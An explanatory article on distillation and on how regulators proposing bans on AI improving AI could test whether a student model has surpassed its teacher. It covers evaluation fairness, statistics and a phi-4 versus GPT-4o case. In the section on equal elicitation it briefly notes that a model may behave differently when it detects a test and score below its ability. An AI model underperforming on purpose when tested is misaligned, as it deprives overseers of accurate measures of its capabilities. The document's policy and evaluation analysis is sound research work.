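# How to define when a student AI model has surpassed its teacher

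## Distillation and the rules that would ask whether a student has surpassed its teacher

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often use it to save money, because a small student can do much of the same work as a large teacher and is cheaper to run. They also use it to build their strongest models, and in those cases the student sometimes surpasses the teacher.

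A student model that surpasses its teacher complicates a ban on AI systems that improve AI systems. Such a ban could allow copying while forbidding the creation of better models, but only if a regulator can tell the two apart. The student usually beats its teacher on some tasks and trails on others, so the regulator needs a stated rule for deciding whether it has surpassed the teacher.

### What the teacher supplies

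Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Ordinary training shows the model only the token that did come next, but a teacher can also supply its probabilities for all the possible tokens. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, the teacher might put 90% on "Canberra", 7% on "Sydney" and almost nothing on "Tuesday". The student learns from these numbers that Canberra is the right answer and that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Tuesday.

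Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced this form of distillation in 2015. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, of a course on post-training (the training a model gets after its first pass through bulk text), writes the quantity to minimise as

$$L = -\sum_{j}\sum_{k} q(k \mid s, u_{<j})\,\log p(k \mid s, u_{<j})$$

where $s$ is the prompt, $u_{<j}$ is the text before position $j$, $k$ runs over the whole vocabulary, $q$ is the teacher's probability and $p$ is the student's. At each position the inner sum, with its minus sign, splits into two parts. One is the teacher's own entropy, a measure of how spread out its guesses are, which the student cannot change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between the two sets of probabilities, which reaches zero only when they agree. Training can therefore shrink the gap and nothing else. A student that did this perfectly would reproduce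 the teacher, mistakes included. If a student surpasses its teacher, the extra ability has to come from some other part of the recipe.

The teacher now more often supplies finished text. A developer sends it a large set of prompts, collects the answers, perhaps throws out the bad ones, and trains the student on the rest as if people had written them. This doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, so it works across companies. Matching probabilities token by token also requires both models to cut text into the same tokens, which Lambert gives as part of the reason that method thrives inside a single developer's family of models. The text may include reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its answer. Providers of closed models stopped returning those traces, and developers turned more often to teachers whose weights anyone can download. The datasets have grown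 quickly. Stanford Alpaca, a 2023 dataset of this kind, held 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, holds 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens.

A known weakness of learning from finished text is that the student trains on passages the teacher wrote but then has to continue its own, so one odd token can lead it into contexts it never saw in training. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer while the teacher scores each token. In the older theory of imitation learning, the expected error over an answer of length $L$ can grow with $L^2$ when the learner trains only on the expert's examples, and with $L$ when the expert corrects the learner's own attempts. Lambert treats this result as an analogy for language models, not a theorem about them.

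### Why the student need not be smaller or weaker

In distillation, a student model of any size learns from a teacher model's outputs. The term usually refers to training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, but the procedure doesn't require the student to be weaker, and several common practices can allow it to surpass the teacher.

Filtering is the simplest way to train a student that could surpass its teacher. If a teacher solves a problem in three attempts out of ten and the developer keeps only the correct attempts, the student trains on answers that are more accurate than the teacher's usual output. Developers can also combine teachers by training one specialist in mathematics and another in code, then distilling both into a single student, with weights that determine which specialist counts for each prompt. Lambert names DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-V2-Flash as models trained this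 way. Such a student could be slightly worse than each specialist in that specialist's field and still be better than both across the two fields combined.

Self-distillation needs no second model, because the teacher is the student itself with a hint added to its prompt. Of all the forms of distillation, it looks most like a machine improving itself. Lambert's example is Composer 2.5, a coding model that Cursor built from the open model Kimi K2.5. During training, a judge checked the model's attempts against a list of common bugs. When it found one, it inserted a hint, and the model was trained towards the continuation it produced with the hint, so that it would later produce similar output without one. Lambert presents the method as a way for developers at the frontier, who have no stronger model to learn from, to keep improving their models.

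A teacher's own scores may also be a poor guide to how much its students will gain. The Decoder's *Reformulating web documents into synthetic data addresses the growing limits* describes an experiment by Datology AI, a company that prepares training data, in which models of different sizes rewrote web pages for another model to train on. Training on a comparison set of web text gave an accuracy of 45.5%. Pages rewritten by a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) gave 47.3%, while rewriters with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters gave 48.8% and 49.2%. The smallest rewriter therefore gave about half of the largest one's gain, and going from 3 to 8 billion parameters added little. Across different families of rewriters, a model's overall benchmark score did not predict the quality of its data. Rewriting existing pages is a fairly simple task, though, and the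 result may not carry over to teachers that have to solve hard problems.

A regulator could not safely assume that students always come out worse than their teachers. The old argument that they must is based on model collapse, in which a model that trains repeatedly on its own output tends to lose rare facts and styles and accumulate small errors. Lambert calls this worry outdated, since collapse mostly affects unfiltered loops with a single model, and developers avoid it by mixing in human text, using varied teachers and filtering heavily.

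### Why a ban would turn on "surpassed"

These bans stem from a fear of recursive self-improvement, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes as a process in which an AI system changes its own design, training or code to become "meaningfully more capable", then uses the improved version to make further improvements. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) calls self-improvement "fraught with danger" and argues for building systems that do research together with people instead. The think tank IFP has made 23 recommendations for handling the automation of AI research, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

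Distillation can form a link in such a loop, because today's student can be tomorrow's teacher. If no student exceeds its teacher, no model in the chain exceeds the first teacher, but if each student is 5% better than the model before it, the tenth student is about 63% better than the first teacher. A rule that let students match their teachers but not surpass them would break the loop while keeping cheap copies legal. Applying that rule requires a surpassing test, which is any stated procedure that takes the scores of a student and a teacher and returns whether the student has surpassed the teacher.

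A student that copies its teacher adds no ability that the teacher lacked, but it can give far more people access to that ability. If the teacher can already help someone break into a power company's network, a cheap student that can do the same is also dangerous. A surpassing test would not flag this student because it only addresses growth in ability, so a regulator worried about the spread of ability would need another rule as well.

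Drafters could avoid the question of surpassing by banning distillation outright. The essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* suggests a moratorium on AIs "used to either improve themselves or train other AIs". That wording would cover all distillation, including making a small, clearly weaker copy of a model to run on a phone. It would be easy to apply, since an inspector would only have to establish where the training data came from. But it would also forbid a practice that, according to Lambert, is now used in nearly every stage of post-training.

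### A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) is a plan, set out with the campaign group ControlAI, to prevent AI from causing human extinction. Its first phase aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. One condition for that phase is referred to in the discussion under the post as "No AIs improving other AIs".

One reader agreed with much of the rest but objected to this condition. The reader thought it covers few dangers that the other conditions miss, or covers them badly. The reader also thought it would be too unpopular to enact, and that a version mild enough to pass would be too weak to be useful. The reader preferred to keep the other conditions and rely more on policy that reacts to dangers as they appear.

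The paper's answer was that the condition is narrower than it sounds, because it applies only to "found systems", its term for AI systems produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people as code. Most software would be unaffected. The reply was that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system today runs on weights found by optimisation, so the burden remains heavy.

The reply is hard to avoid for distillation, where practically every teacher and student is a found system. The definition specifies what kind of system may not do the improving, but not what counts as an improvement. If "improving" means leaving the student better than it was before training, all successful distillation breaks the rule. If it means producing a model better than the one that helped make it, a student may copy its teacher but not surpass it. Neither the post's summary of the plan nor the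 authors' replies indicate which reading is meant, and they define no test of surpassing.

In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which builds on *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI asks countries to prohibit "superintelligence precursors such as automated AI research and hacking". This ban concerns what a model can do, whereas the older condition concerned how a model was made. Under the newer wording, a student could surpass its teacher at chemistry homework without violating the ban.

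### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training by the amount of computation it uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

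| Size of the training run | What the draft agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors; only techniques on a whitelist |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for post-training | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 FLOP, for any training | Prohibited |

The upper limit is slightly below the computation used to train strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues put at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Post-training, which includes any further training of models that predate the agreement, has a lower limit because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with public weights. Nobody can recall those weights, but the coalition could still stop people from modifying them heavily.

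None of the draft's twenty definitions covers distillation, a teacher, a student or surpassing. The draft covers distillation only indirectly, because fine-tuning counts as a training run and "data generation" counts among the methods used to create frontier models. A developer who wanted to distil above 10^22 FLOP would need the technique to be on the whitelist. If the technique were listed and the run approved, the student could surpass its teacher without breaking the training limits.

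Many distillation runs would fall below the oversight line altogether. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the 10 billion tokens of OpenThoughts 3 costs a student with 32 billion parameters about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the amount at which monitoring begins. (The draft's definition of a training run concerns the computation that adjusts the student; it does not mention what the teacher spends on writing the data.)

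The draft also restricts research, and these restrictions bear more closely on whether a student has surpassed its teacher. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the restricted areas include training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or allow such systems to be built with far less computation. A new distillation method could fall under either category, and under the second even if its students never surpassed their teachers. The draft leaves the coalition's technical body to decide how much counts as "significantly".

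Scher and colleagues limit computation as a proxy for capabilities because it can be estimated before training. They write that they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system", but that nobody can confidently predict those capabilities in advance. This is a serious difficulty for any rule about surpassing, because a developer can forecast quite well how much computation a run will use but can only guess whether the student will beat the teacher. A surpassing test therefore can't decide whether to permit a run beforehand and has to be applied to an existing model, either finished or saved partway through training. The draft allows the technical body to ask for saved versions of a model during a monitored run, pause the run if it finds worrying abilities, and test new models in order to revise the limits, but none of these measures involves comparing a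 student with its teacher.

### A worked pair

Neither proposal supplies a test, so someone applying such a rule would have to choose one, and the choice matters most when the scores are mixed. The numbers below show the percentage of problems that two invented models solve in five areas. A list of a model's scores, one for each task or domain, is called a capability profile.

| | Maths | Science | Coding | Factual recall | Hacking |
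|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 80 | 56 | 83 | 10 | 30 |
| Teacher | 74 | 51 | 88 | 40 | 25 |

The student might be a small model trained on a large teacher's filtered reasoning traces. It solves maths and science problems better than the teacher but is slightly worse at coding. It has retained few of the teacher's facts, and it is somewhat better at breaking into computer systems, which its developer may not have intended. Whether it has surpassed its teacher depends on which of five kinds of test is used.

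- A task-by-task test compares the two models on each task separately and applies a rule to the pattern of wins and losses.
- An averaging test combines each model's scores into a single mean and compares the means.
- An ability-scale test gives each model one number, fitted statistically from its scores on many benchmarks of differing difficulty.
- An effective-compute test converts each model's performance into the training computation that a fixed reference recipe would need to reach it.
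- A dangerous-capability test compares the models only on abilities that could enable severe harm, such as offensive hacking, weapons development or automating AI research.

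## Choosing the versions to compare and testing them fairly

The table for the worked pair has one row for each model and a single number in each cell. In practice, a teacher may exist in several versions, with or without tools and safeguards, and its score on the same problems depends on how much computation the tester allows. These choices can change whether the student counts as surpassing the teacher, so a rule has to fix them before testing.

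Official guidance covers much of the testing. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft set of voluntary practices for testing models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring method. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. It comes from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies whose members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. It does not cover how to interpret results, so a regulator can use it to obtain scores for the student and the teacher, but not to decide whether those scores show that the student has surpassed the teacher.

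### Which version of the teacher

The obvious baseline is the exact version of the teacher that generated the training data. The rule exists to stop a chain in which each model is better than the one that made it, and only that version made this student. Suppose the teacher scored 74% in maths when it generated the data in March, and its developer released an update under the same name in September that scores 82%. The student in the worked example, at 80%, has surpassed the version that taught it but not the update. If the rule used the current release, a developer could make a student comply by waiting for its teacher to improve.

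The original version of the teacher may no longer be available. Developers retire old models, and when the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer may know only its name and the date. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record both the model version and the provider that served it, because the same model can have materially different capabilities when run by different providers. One provider might limit how much text the model can read, or store its weights at lower precision. To test whether a student has surpassed its teacher, those records would have to start when the teacher generates the student's training data, and someone would have to keep the teacher's weights. Without the records and weights, nobody could repeat the test, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires model evaluations to be reproducible.

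Tools raise the teacher's score too. Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 15 hard coding tasks. On its first attempt the model solved 66.7% on average. They then put it in a harness, a program that ran its code, returned the errors and let it revise, and it solved all 15 in each of three runs. A student that scored 80% on these tasks would be 13 points ahead of the bare model and 20 points behind the same model in its harness. (The harness used the same tests for feedback and for scoring, so the perfect result partly reflects the chance to revise against the mark scheme.)

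If the teacher used tools to write the training data, the fair baseline is the teacher with those tools, and the student should have them too. For example, Li and Shi trained a student on filtered work that a much larger model had produced inside the harness. The student solved more problems once they put it back in the harness.

A rule meant to detect self-improvement through self-distillation needs a different baseline, the starting model without its hint. The teacher is the starting model with its hint, so even a perfectly successful student only matches it. A developer could repeat the process many times, improving the model in every round, and never produce a student that surpassed its teacher.

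### When there are several teachers

Many students learn from more than one teacher. Suppose one teacher scores 90% in maths and 60% in coding, another scores 60% in maths and 90% in coding, and a student that learns from both scores 86% in each. The student is 11 points above the best single teacher's average of 75%, but 4 points below the best teacher score in each subject, so it has surpassed its teachers only by the first measure.

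The second bar doesn't correspond to any existing model. It suits a rule about whether the student can do anything that none of its teachers could, and it would permit almost any merging of specialists. The best single teacher is a more suitable bar for a rule against building more capable models, because the merged student is a better general model than any of its teachers and could be the teacher in the next round.

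The highest of several teachers' scores also tends to overstate the best teacher's ability, because it is partly luck. Suppose five teachers have the same true ability, 70%, and each measured score has a standard error (its typical chance error) of 2 percentage points. The highest of the five scores will average about 72.3%. A developer could therefore make a student look weaker by listing more teachers. The tester can avoid this by using one set of questions to pick the best teacher and another to compare it with the student.

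*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) offers a method for comparing any number of models at once. The method treats the questions, or groups of related questions, as a random sample and corrects for the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes tried it on six open models that had all answered the same 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. He found that claims about which of two models ranked higher held up only when the analysis both compared the models question by question and applied the correction.

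### Safeguards on or off

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, often by making it refuse. Tests usually count a refusal as a failure, so safeguards can make a model seem less capable than it is. In the worked pair, the student solves 30% of the hacking problems and the teacher 25%. Suppose the teacher was tested with its safeguards on and refused a fifth of the problems. If it would have solved those at the same rate as the rest, it would have scored about 31% without refusals, slightly more than the student.

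NAAIMES bases the choice on the purpose of the test and asks evaluators to document it, along with any attempt to get around the safeguards. Testing with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user can get from a model. A rule about growth in ability requires turning them off for both models, because a student doesn't become more capable than its teacher by refusing less. If the teacher is closed, the company that owns it has to cooperate. An outsider who tries to break the safeguards will probably remove only some of the refusals, which leaves the teacher's score too low.

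### How the testing budget changes the verdict

Li and Shi also compared their 8-billion-parameter student with its teacher on 44 tasks unlike those the student had trained on. The teacher solved 20 with one attempt at each. The student solved 9 in one run and 11 in another, and Li and Shi give the average as 0.51 of the teacher's score. When they counted a task as solved if the student solved it in either run, its total rose to 14, or 0.70 of the teacher's score.

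The teacher had one attempt in both ratios. If a second attempt had added four tasks to its total, the student's 14 tasks would have been 0.58 of the teacher's score rather than 0.70. The rise from 0.51 to 0.70 therefore shows how much a second attempt helped the student, but it doesn't show that the gap narrows when both models get the same number of attempts.

The number of attempts can also change which training method looks better. On a second set of 18 tasks, Li and Shi compared this student with a version given further reinforcement training. With one attempt the two were close, at 31% and 28%. With three attempts the original student solved 56% and the further-trained version 39%, because the extra training had made that version's attempts more alike.

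That second set contained only tasks that the teacher had failed at its first attempt, so the teacher's score was 0 out of 18 by construction. The student solved 8 in its first run. Any model that solved a single task would beat the teacher on such a set, and the teacher might beat its own score on a second try. A test of whether the student has surpassed the teacher can't use problems chosen by looking at either model's mistakes. Li and Shi take their ratios from the 44 tasks and don't use the second set for such a test.

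For models that work through long tasks with tools, the budget is mostly a limit on tokens. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised that limit step by step and recorded what each model could do. Models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%, but extra tokens made little difference on a set of health questions. AISI concluded that a model's capability is a curve over the budget, and that a score taken while the curve is still rising is only a lower bound.

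AISI found that newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones. It compared generations of models, not students with teachers, but a teacher could also gain more than its distilled student. The student may do as well as its teacher on short problems but stop making progress on long ones. A small budget would then cut the teacher off on the problems where it is stronger.

The limits can differ greatly. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes tests that allow 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, which is 10 to 1,000 times the usual limit, and up to 999 submissions. A score from such a test is hardly comparable to one from a test that allows a single short answer.

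#### A lead that should vanish with more steps

The clearest cases of students beating their teachers at the same budget come from discrete diffusion models, which don't write one token after another. One common version starts with a block of blanks and fills them in over several steps, choosing multiple tokens at each step as if they were independent. With fewer steps, the model chooses more tokens at once, and more of them don't fit together. Distillation is meant to produce a student that needs fewer steps.

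In *Beyond Single Tokens*, Hoogeboom, Ruhe and colleagues (2026) distilled such models at Google DeepMind. The table gives their FID scores for small images. FID measures distance from real images, so lower is better.

| Steps | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | – | 122.9 | 20.0 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Student | 12.7 | 5.3 | 3.5 | – | – |

Whether the student has surpassed the teacher depends on the number of steps each one gets. At 16 steps the student is far ahead, and its score is better than the teacher's at 1,024 steps. At 8 steps, its score is worse than the teacher's at 256.

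Hoogeboom and colleagues suggest that the students outperform their teachers because of how the teachers were trained. Ordinary training pushes a model to give some probability to everything in its data, so it produces a fair number of odd outputs. Their distillation method moves the student towards more typical ones.

They expect the lead to vanish as the number of steps increases, because training pulls the student's predictions towards the teacher's at each step. When the steps are very small, treating the tokens as independent introduces almost no error, so a student whose predictions match the teacher's at every step must produce the same range of outputs as the teacher. A student that was ahead at 32 steps would therefore get worse at some point as the steps increased, until it was level with its teacher. This argument is theoretical, and they did not run their students for long enough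 to see it happen. Their text results contain at most a faint sign of it. One student's error fell to 0.225 at 32 steps and rose to 0.231 at 64, still well below its teacher's best of 0.275.

A regulator would find that this student had surpassed its teacher when testing at 16 steps, but would expect a tie at several thousand. The student's speed at making good images is a real improvement, but its best images may be no better than the teacher's.

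### What equal elicitation means

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing time and fine-tuning that a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability. People generally agree that both models should get equal elicitation, but "equal" has at least three meanings.

Giving both models the same token limit is the easiest option to check, because the tester can confirm it from the logs. But a token from a large teacher takes far more computation than one from a small student, and a model that writes out long reasoning will hit the limit sooner than a terse one.

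Comparing the student and teacher at equal cost shows what someone with a fixed budget could get done with each. Li and Shi put the cost of running their student at about a tenth of the teacher's, so the student would get about ten attempts for each of the teacher's. Extra attempts help less than they would if each were independent, because a model tends to fail the same problems again. With an independent 23% chance of success on each attempt, the student would have solved about 18 of the 44 tasks in two attempts, but it solved 14. Extra attempts also help only if there is a way to pick out the right answer, such as a set of tests. A verdict based on cost could also change whenever a provider changed its prices.

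The remaining option is to test each model at its best, using the prompts that suit it and raising the budget until its score stops improving. This is the most expensive of the three options, but it comes closest to the purpose of the rule, because a developer who uses the student to build the next model will run it in whatever way works best. Running cost also matters, since a loop can use a cheaper model more often, but a rule that counted it would treat nearly every small student as an improvement.

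NAAIMES makes a similar distinction. Every model should always be scored the same way, but prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. A prompt that works badly for one model reveals little about its ability.

Testing each model at its best leaves room for gaming. A developer who wants its student to pass as a copy has a reason to spend far more time tuning the teacher's prompts than the student's. One remedy is to have the same outside team tune both models, with the same hours and number of trials, and publish the whole curve for each. NAAIMES also tells evaluators to tune on different problems from those they report, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the problems for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. A model may also behave differently when it detects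 a test, and so score below its ability.

### Contamination that comes through the teacher

A benchmark is contaminated when a model has trained on its questions or on close copies of them. Distillation can cause this in new ways. For example, a developer may send the teacher prompts that resemble a well-known benchmark and keep only the correct answers, so the student trains on thousands of worked solutions to near-copies of the test questions. Developers usually search the training data for strings of words that also appear in the benchmark, but this search misses questions that the teacher has rephrased.

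A teacher trained on the benchmark can pass some of the benefit to its student through unrelated text. *Data Laundering* (2024) showed that this could raise a student's score across several model types and datasets. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier paper, trained teachers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, including those they later used as the test. The teachers then wrote either answers to general questions or plain sequences of numbers, and students trained on 3,000 of these. Students trained only on numbers gained 3.2 points on average, and those trained on the general answers gained 4.8.

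The result with number sequences is weaker than it looks. For one student, the researchers repeated the experiment with a clean teacher that had never trained on GPQA. Training on this teacher's number sequences raised the student's score from 26.3% to 28.3%, compared with 29.8% for the contaminated teacher's. That difference is only three of the test's 198 questions, and most settings had a single training run, so it could easily be luck. With the general answers, the difference was ten questions, which is more convincing. The gap between the two kinds of teacher was wider for this student on a test of school science, but the teacher for that test had trained on separate practice questions, so the student may have learned some real science. Averaged over all the students, the gains on that test were smaller than on GPQA.

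The effect of contamination on a surpassing test depends on which model it helps more. One contaminated teacher scored 56.6% on GPQA, compared with 24.2% for the same model without the extra training. The students gained a few points at most. Contaminating the teacher therefore raises its score much more than the student's, which could hide a student that had really surpassed it. Near-copies of the benchmark in the student's own data have the opposite effect and give the student a false lead.

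Testers can deal with both problems by writing new questions after the student's training data is complete and keeping them private, so that neither developer sees them. If the teacher has tools, testers should also cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it, since models sometimes look up the answers.

### How large a lead the test can detect

Even with the right versions and clean questions, a lead may be luck. Both models should answer the same questions, so that the tester can compare them one question at a time. Give each question a score of +1 if only the student is right, −1 if only the teacher is right, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. The average of these scores is the student's lead, $\Delta$. The average of their squares is $d$, the share of questions on which exactly one model is right. The variance is therefore $d - \Delta^2$, and with $n$ questions the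 standard error of the lead is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

This applies a formula from *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) to answers scored as right or wrong. The formula divides the standard deviation of the per-question differences by the square root of $n$ to get the standard error. By convention, a lead is clear if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

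In the worked example, the student scores 80% in maths and the teacher scores 74%, so $\Delta$ is 0.06. Suppose that on 20% of the questions, one model is right and the other is wrong.

| Questions | Standard error | Plausible range for the lead (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 points | 2 to 10 points |
| 125 | 4.0 points | −2 to 14 points |
| 30 | 8.1 points | −10 to 22 points |

The same 6-point lead is clear with 500 questions but can't be distinguished from noise with 30. The middle row shows the 125 questions left when a tester sets aside three quarters of a 500-question benchmark for tuning, so careful elicitation can leave too few questions to tell whether the lead is real. A 6-point lead would just reach the threshold with about 210 questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size, the tester would need about 430.

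Comparing the two averages without matching the questions wastes information. For the 500-question test, it would raise the standard error from 2.0 points to 2.7. Matching should reduce the standard error more for a student that closely copies its teacher, because the two will disagree on fewer questions.

Asking each question several times also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from the choice of test questions and noise from variation in a model's answers between attempts. Across a very large number of model pairs, the noise in the answers was usually greater, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it. On a coding benchmark of 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 points before an unmatched comparison could separate them. Matching the questions reduced this to 8 points, and adding repeated answers reduced it to between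 2 and 4. Wang also notes that the usual error calculation needs more than about 100 questions, so the 30-question range above is only a rough guide.

The formula assumes the questions are independent. Ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten about different passages, and repeated answers to one question do not count as new questions. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, cites work in which standard errors that account for such grouping were more than three times as large as the usual ones. It also reanalyses a public ranking, in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical reported standard errors are 40–60% too small. If the same were true of the 500-question test, the real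 standard error would be between 3.3 and 5 points, and the student's 6-point lead in maths would no longer be clear.

In February 2026, NIST published further guidance on statistical models that estimate this uncertainty and demonstrated them with 22 AI models on three benchmarks. A rule could adopt such a method by reference, but it would still have to state how many questions each area needs. That number is likely to be hardest to reach for hacking, because realistic problems take a long time to build and millions of tokens to run.

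## Comparing student and teacher task by task

Once both models have fair scores, a tester can compare them one task at a time, without deciding how many points in maths make up for a point in factual recall. The regulator still needs a rule for turning the list of wins and losses into a verdict, and the obvious rules give different results.

### Any-win, majority and dominance

Suppose there are $k$ tasks, and on task $i$ the student scores $s_i$ and the teacher scores $t_i$.

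| Test | The student has surpassed the teacher if | Worked pair |
|---|---|---|
| Any-win | $s_i > t_i$ on at least one task | Yes |
| Majority | $s_i > t_i$ on more than $k/2$ tasks | Yes, 3 of 5 |
| Dominance | $s_i \geq t_i$ on every task and $s_i > t_i$ on at least one | No |

In the worked example, the student leads the teacher by 6 points in maths, 5 in science and 5 in hacking, but trails by 5 in coding and 30 in factual recall. Neither model dominates the other, since each loses on some tasks.

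The any-win test detects whether the student can do anything better than its teacher. It suits a regulator who wants to catch every new ability, but it doesn't show which model is better overall. By the same test, the teacher in the worked pair has also surpassed the student, because it is better at coding.

The majority test picks one winner here, but it ignores the size of each win, so the student's 30-point deficit in factual recall counts no more than its 5-point deficit in coding. It can also rank models in a cycle. Suppose a model scores 60, 70 and 80 on three tasks, its student scores 70, 80 and 60, and that student's own student scores 80, 60 and 70. Each student beats its teacher on two of the three tasks, so a regulator using the test would record two cases of self-improvement, even though the original model also beats the last one on two of the three.

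Dominance can't be circular, but comparing each student only with its own teacher can miss cases where a model dominates an earlier one in its chain. Suppose a teacher scores 50 on each of two tasks, its student scores 70 and 45, and the student's student scores 65 and 65. Neither student dominates its own teacher, yet the last model scores 15 points higher than the original on both tasks. To catch such cases, a regulator would have to compare each student with every earlier model in its chain.

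### Why dominance leaves most pairs unranked

When neither model dominates the other, the two are incomparable. This differs from a tie because each model may be far ahead on some tasks.

Dominance is hard to dispute because a model that dominates another also has a higher weighted average for any positive task weights. But when there are many tasks, neither model usually dominates. Suppose a student is generally better than its teacher and has a 90% chance of leading on any given task, independently of the others. Its chance of leading on every task would be 59% with 5 tasks, 12% with 20, and 0.5% with 50. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so the chance should fall more slowly, but it still falls as tasks are added. Adding a task can end a model's dominance, but can create it only if the two models were tied on all the other tasks.

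A rule that forbade only dominance would therefore be easy to satisfy. A developer could leave one weakness in the student, or persuade the regulator to include a task that the student does badly.

The same problem arises when leading models are compared on only a few tasks. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) uses people's preferences between pairs of answers to score models on coding, maths and following instructions. It finds three models that no other model beats on all three tasks, so dominance can't rank these three against each other.

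Small chance differences can also block dominance. If a student is 10 points ahead on 19 tasks and 0.1 points behind on one, it doesn't dominate its teacher. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that allows for noise, in which one model dominates another if it is significantly better on at least one measure and significantly worse on none. The paper compares 13 models on the running time, energy use and memory use of the code the models wrote. No other model significantly beat GPT-6 Astra on any of the three measures, so GPT-6 Astra dominated every model that it significantly beat on at least one.

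This version needs a minimum number of questions per task, because a short test can miss a real loss. In the worked pair, a 5-point deficit in coding would be statistically significant with 500 questions but not with 125, assuming that one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions. The 30-point deficit in factual recall would be significant with either number of questions.

Students most often beat their teachers on every measure when the measures cover a narrow range of tasks. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained small models to recognise which sprays of particles in a collider came from a top quark. They distilled ParT, a teacher with 2.1 million parameters, into five students with about 200,000 each. All five beat ParT on all three measures. Agarwal and colleagues give as one reason that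 the students also learned from the correct labels. ParT was also the weakest of their six teachers, and the three measures all describe performance on the same task, whereas a general-purpose student could fall behind its teacher on many different tasks.

Distillation can even leave a student incomparable with its earlier self, the baseline for self-distillation, by making it better at some tasks and worse at others. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers far outperformed the students, then trained the students on the teachers' correct answers. When they compared a small and a large teacher, students generally improved on 11 of the tasks, but at least one student got worse on each of the other four. These were mostly single runs on small test sets, so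 the result for any one task is uncertain.

### Phi-4 and GPT-4o

Microsoft released phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, in December 2024. Its teacher was OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but the pair is useful because *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) claims that the student "substantially surpasses its teacher model on STEM-focused QA capabilities" and gives scores for both on 13 benchmarks, seven of which are shown below.

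| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| ArenaHard | Answers to difficult user requests | 75.4 | 75.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across subjects | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| HumanEval | Short coding problems | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 63.0 | 84.8 |
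| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 3.0 | 39.4 |

GPT-4o also leads on the other six benchmarks. Phi-4 wins on 2 of the 13, so it has surpassed its teacher under the any-win test but not under the majority test, and neither model dominates the other.

The claim was limited to science and maths questions, and it is well supported in maths. Abdin and colleagues also tested phi-4 on competitions held in November 2024, after they had collected all the training data, and it outscored much larger models. The science lead is less certain. The commonly used version of GPQA has 198 questions, so the 5.5-point lead is about 11 questions. If one model was right and the other wrong on 30% of the questions, the 95% confidence interval for the lead would run from about −2 to 13 points.

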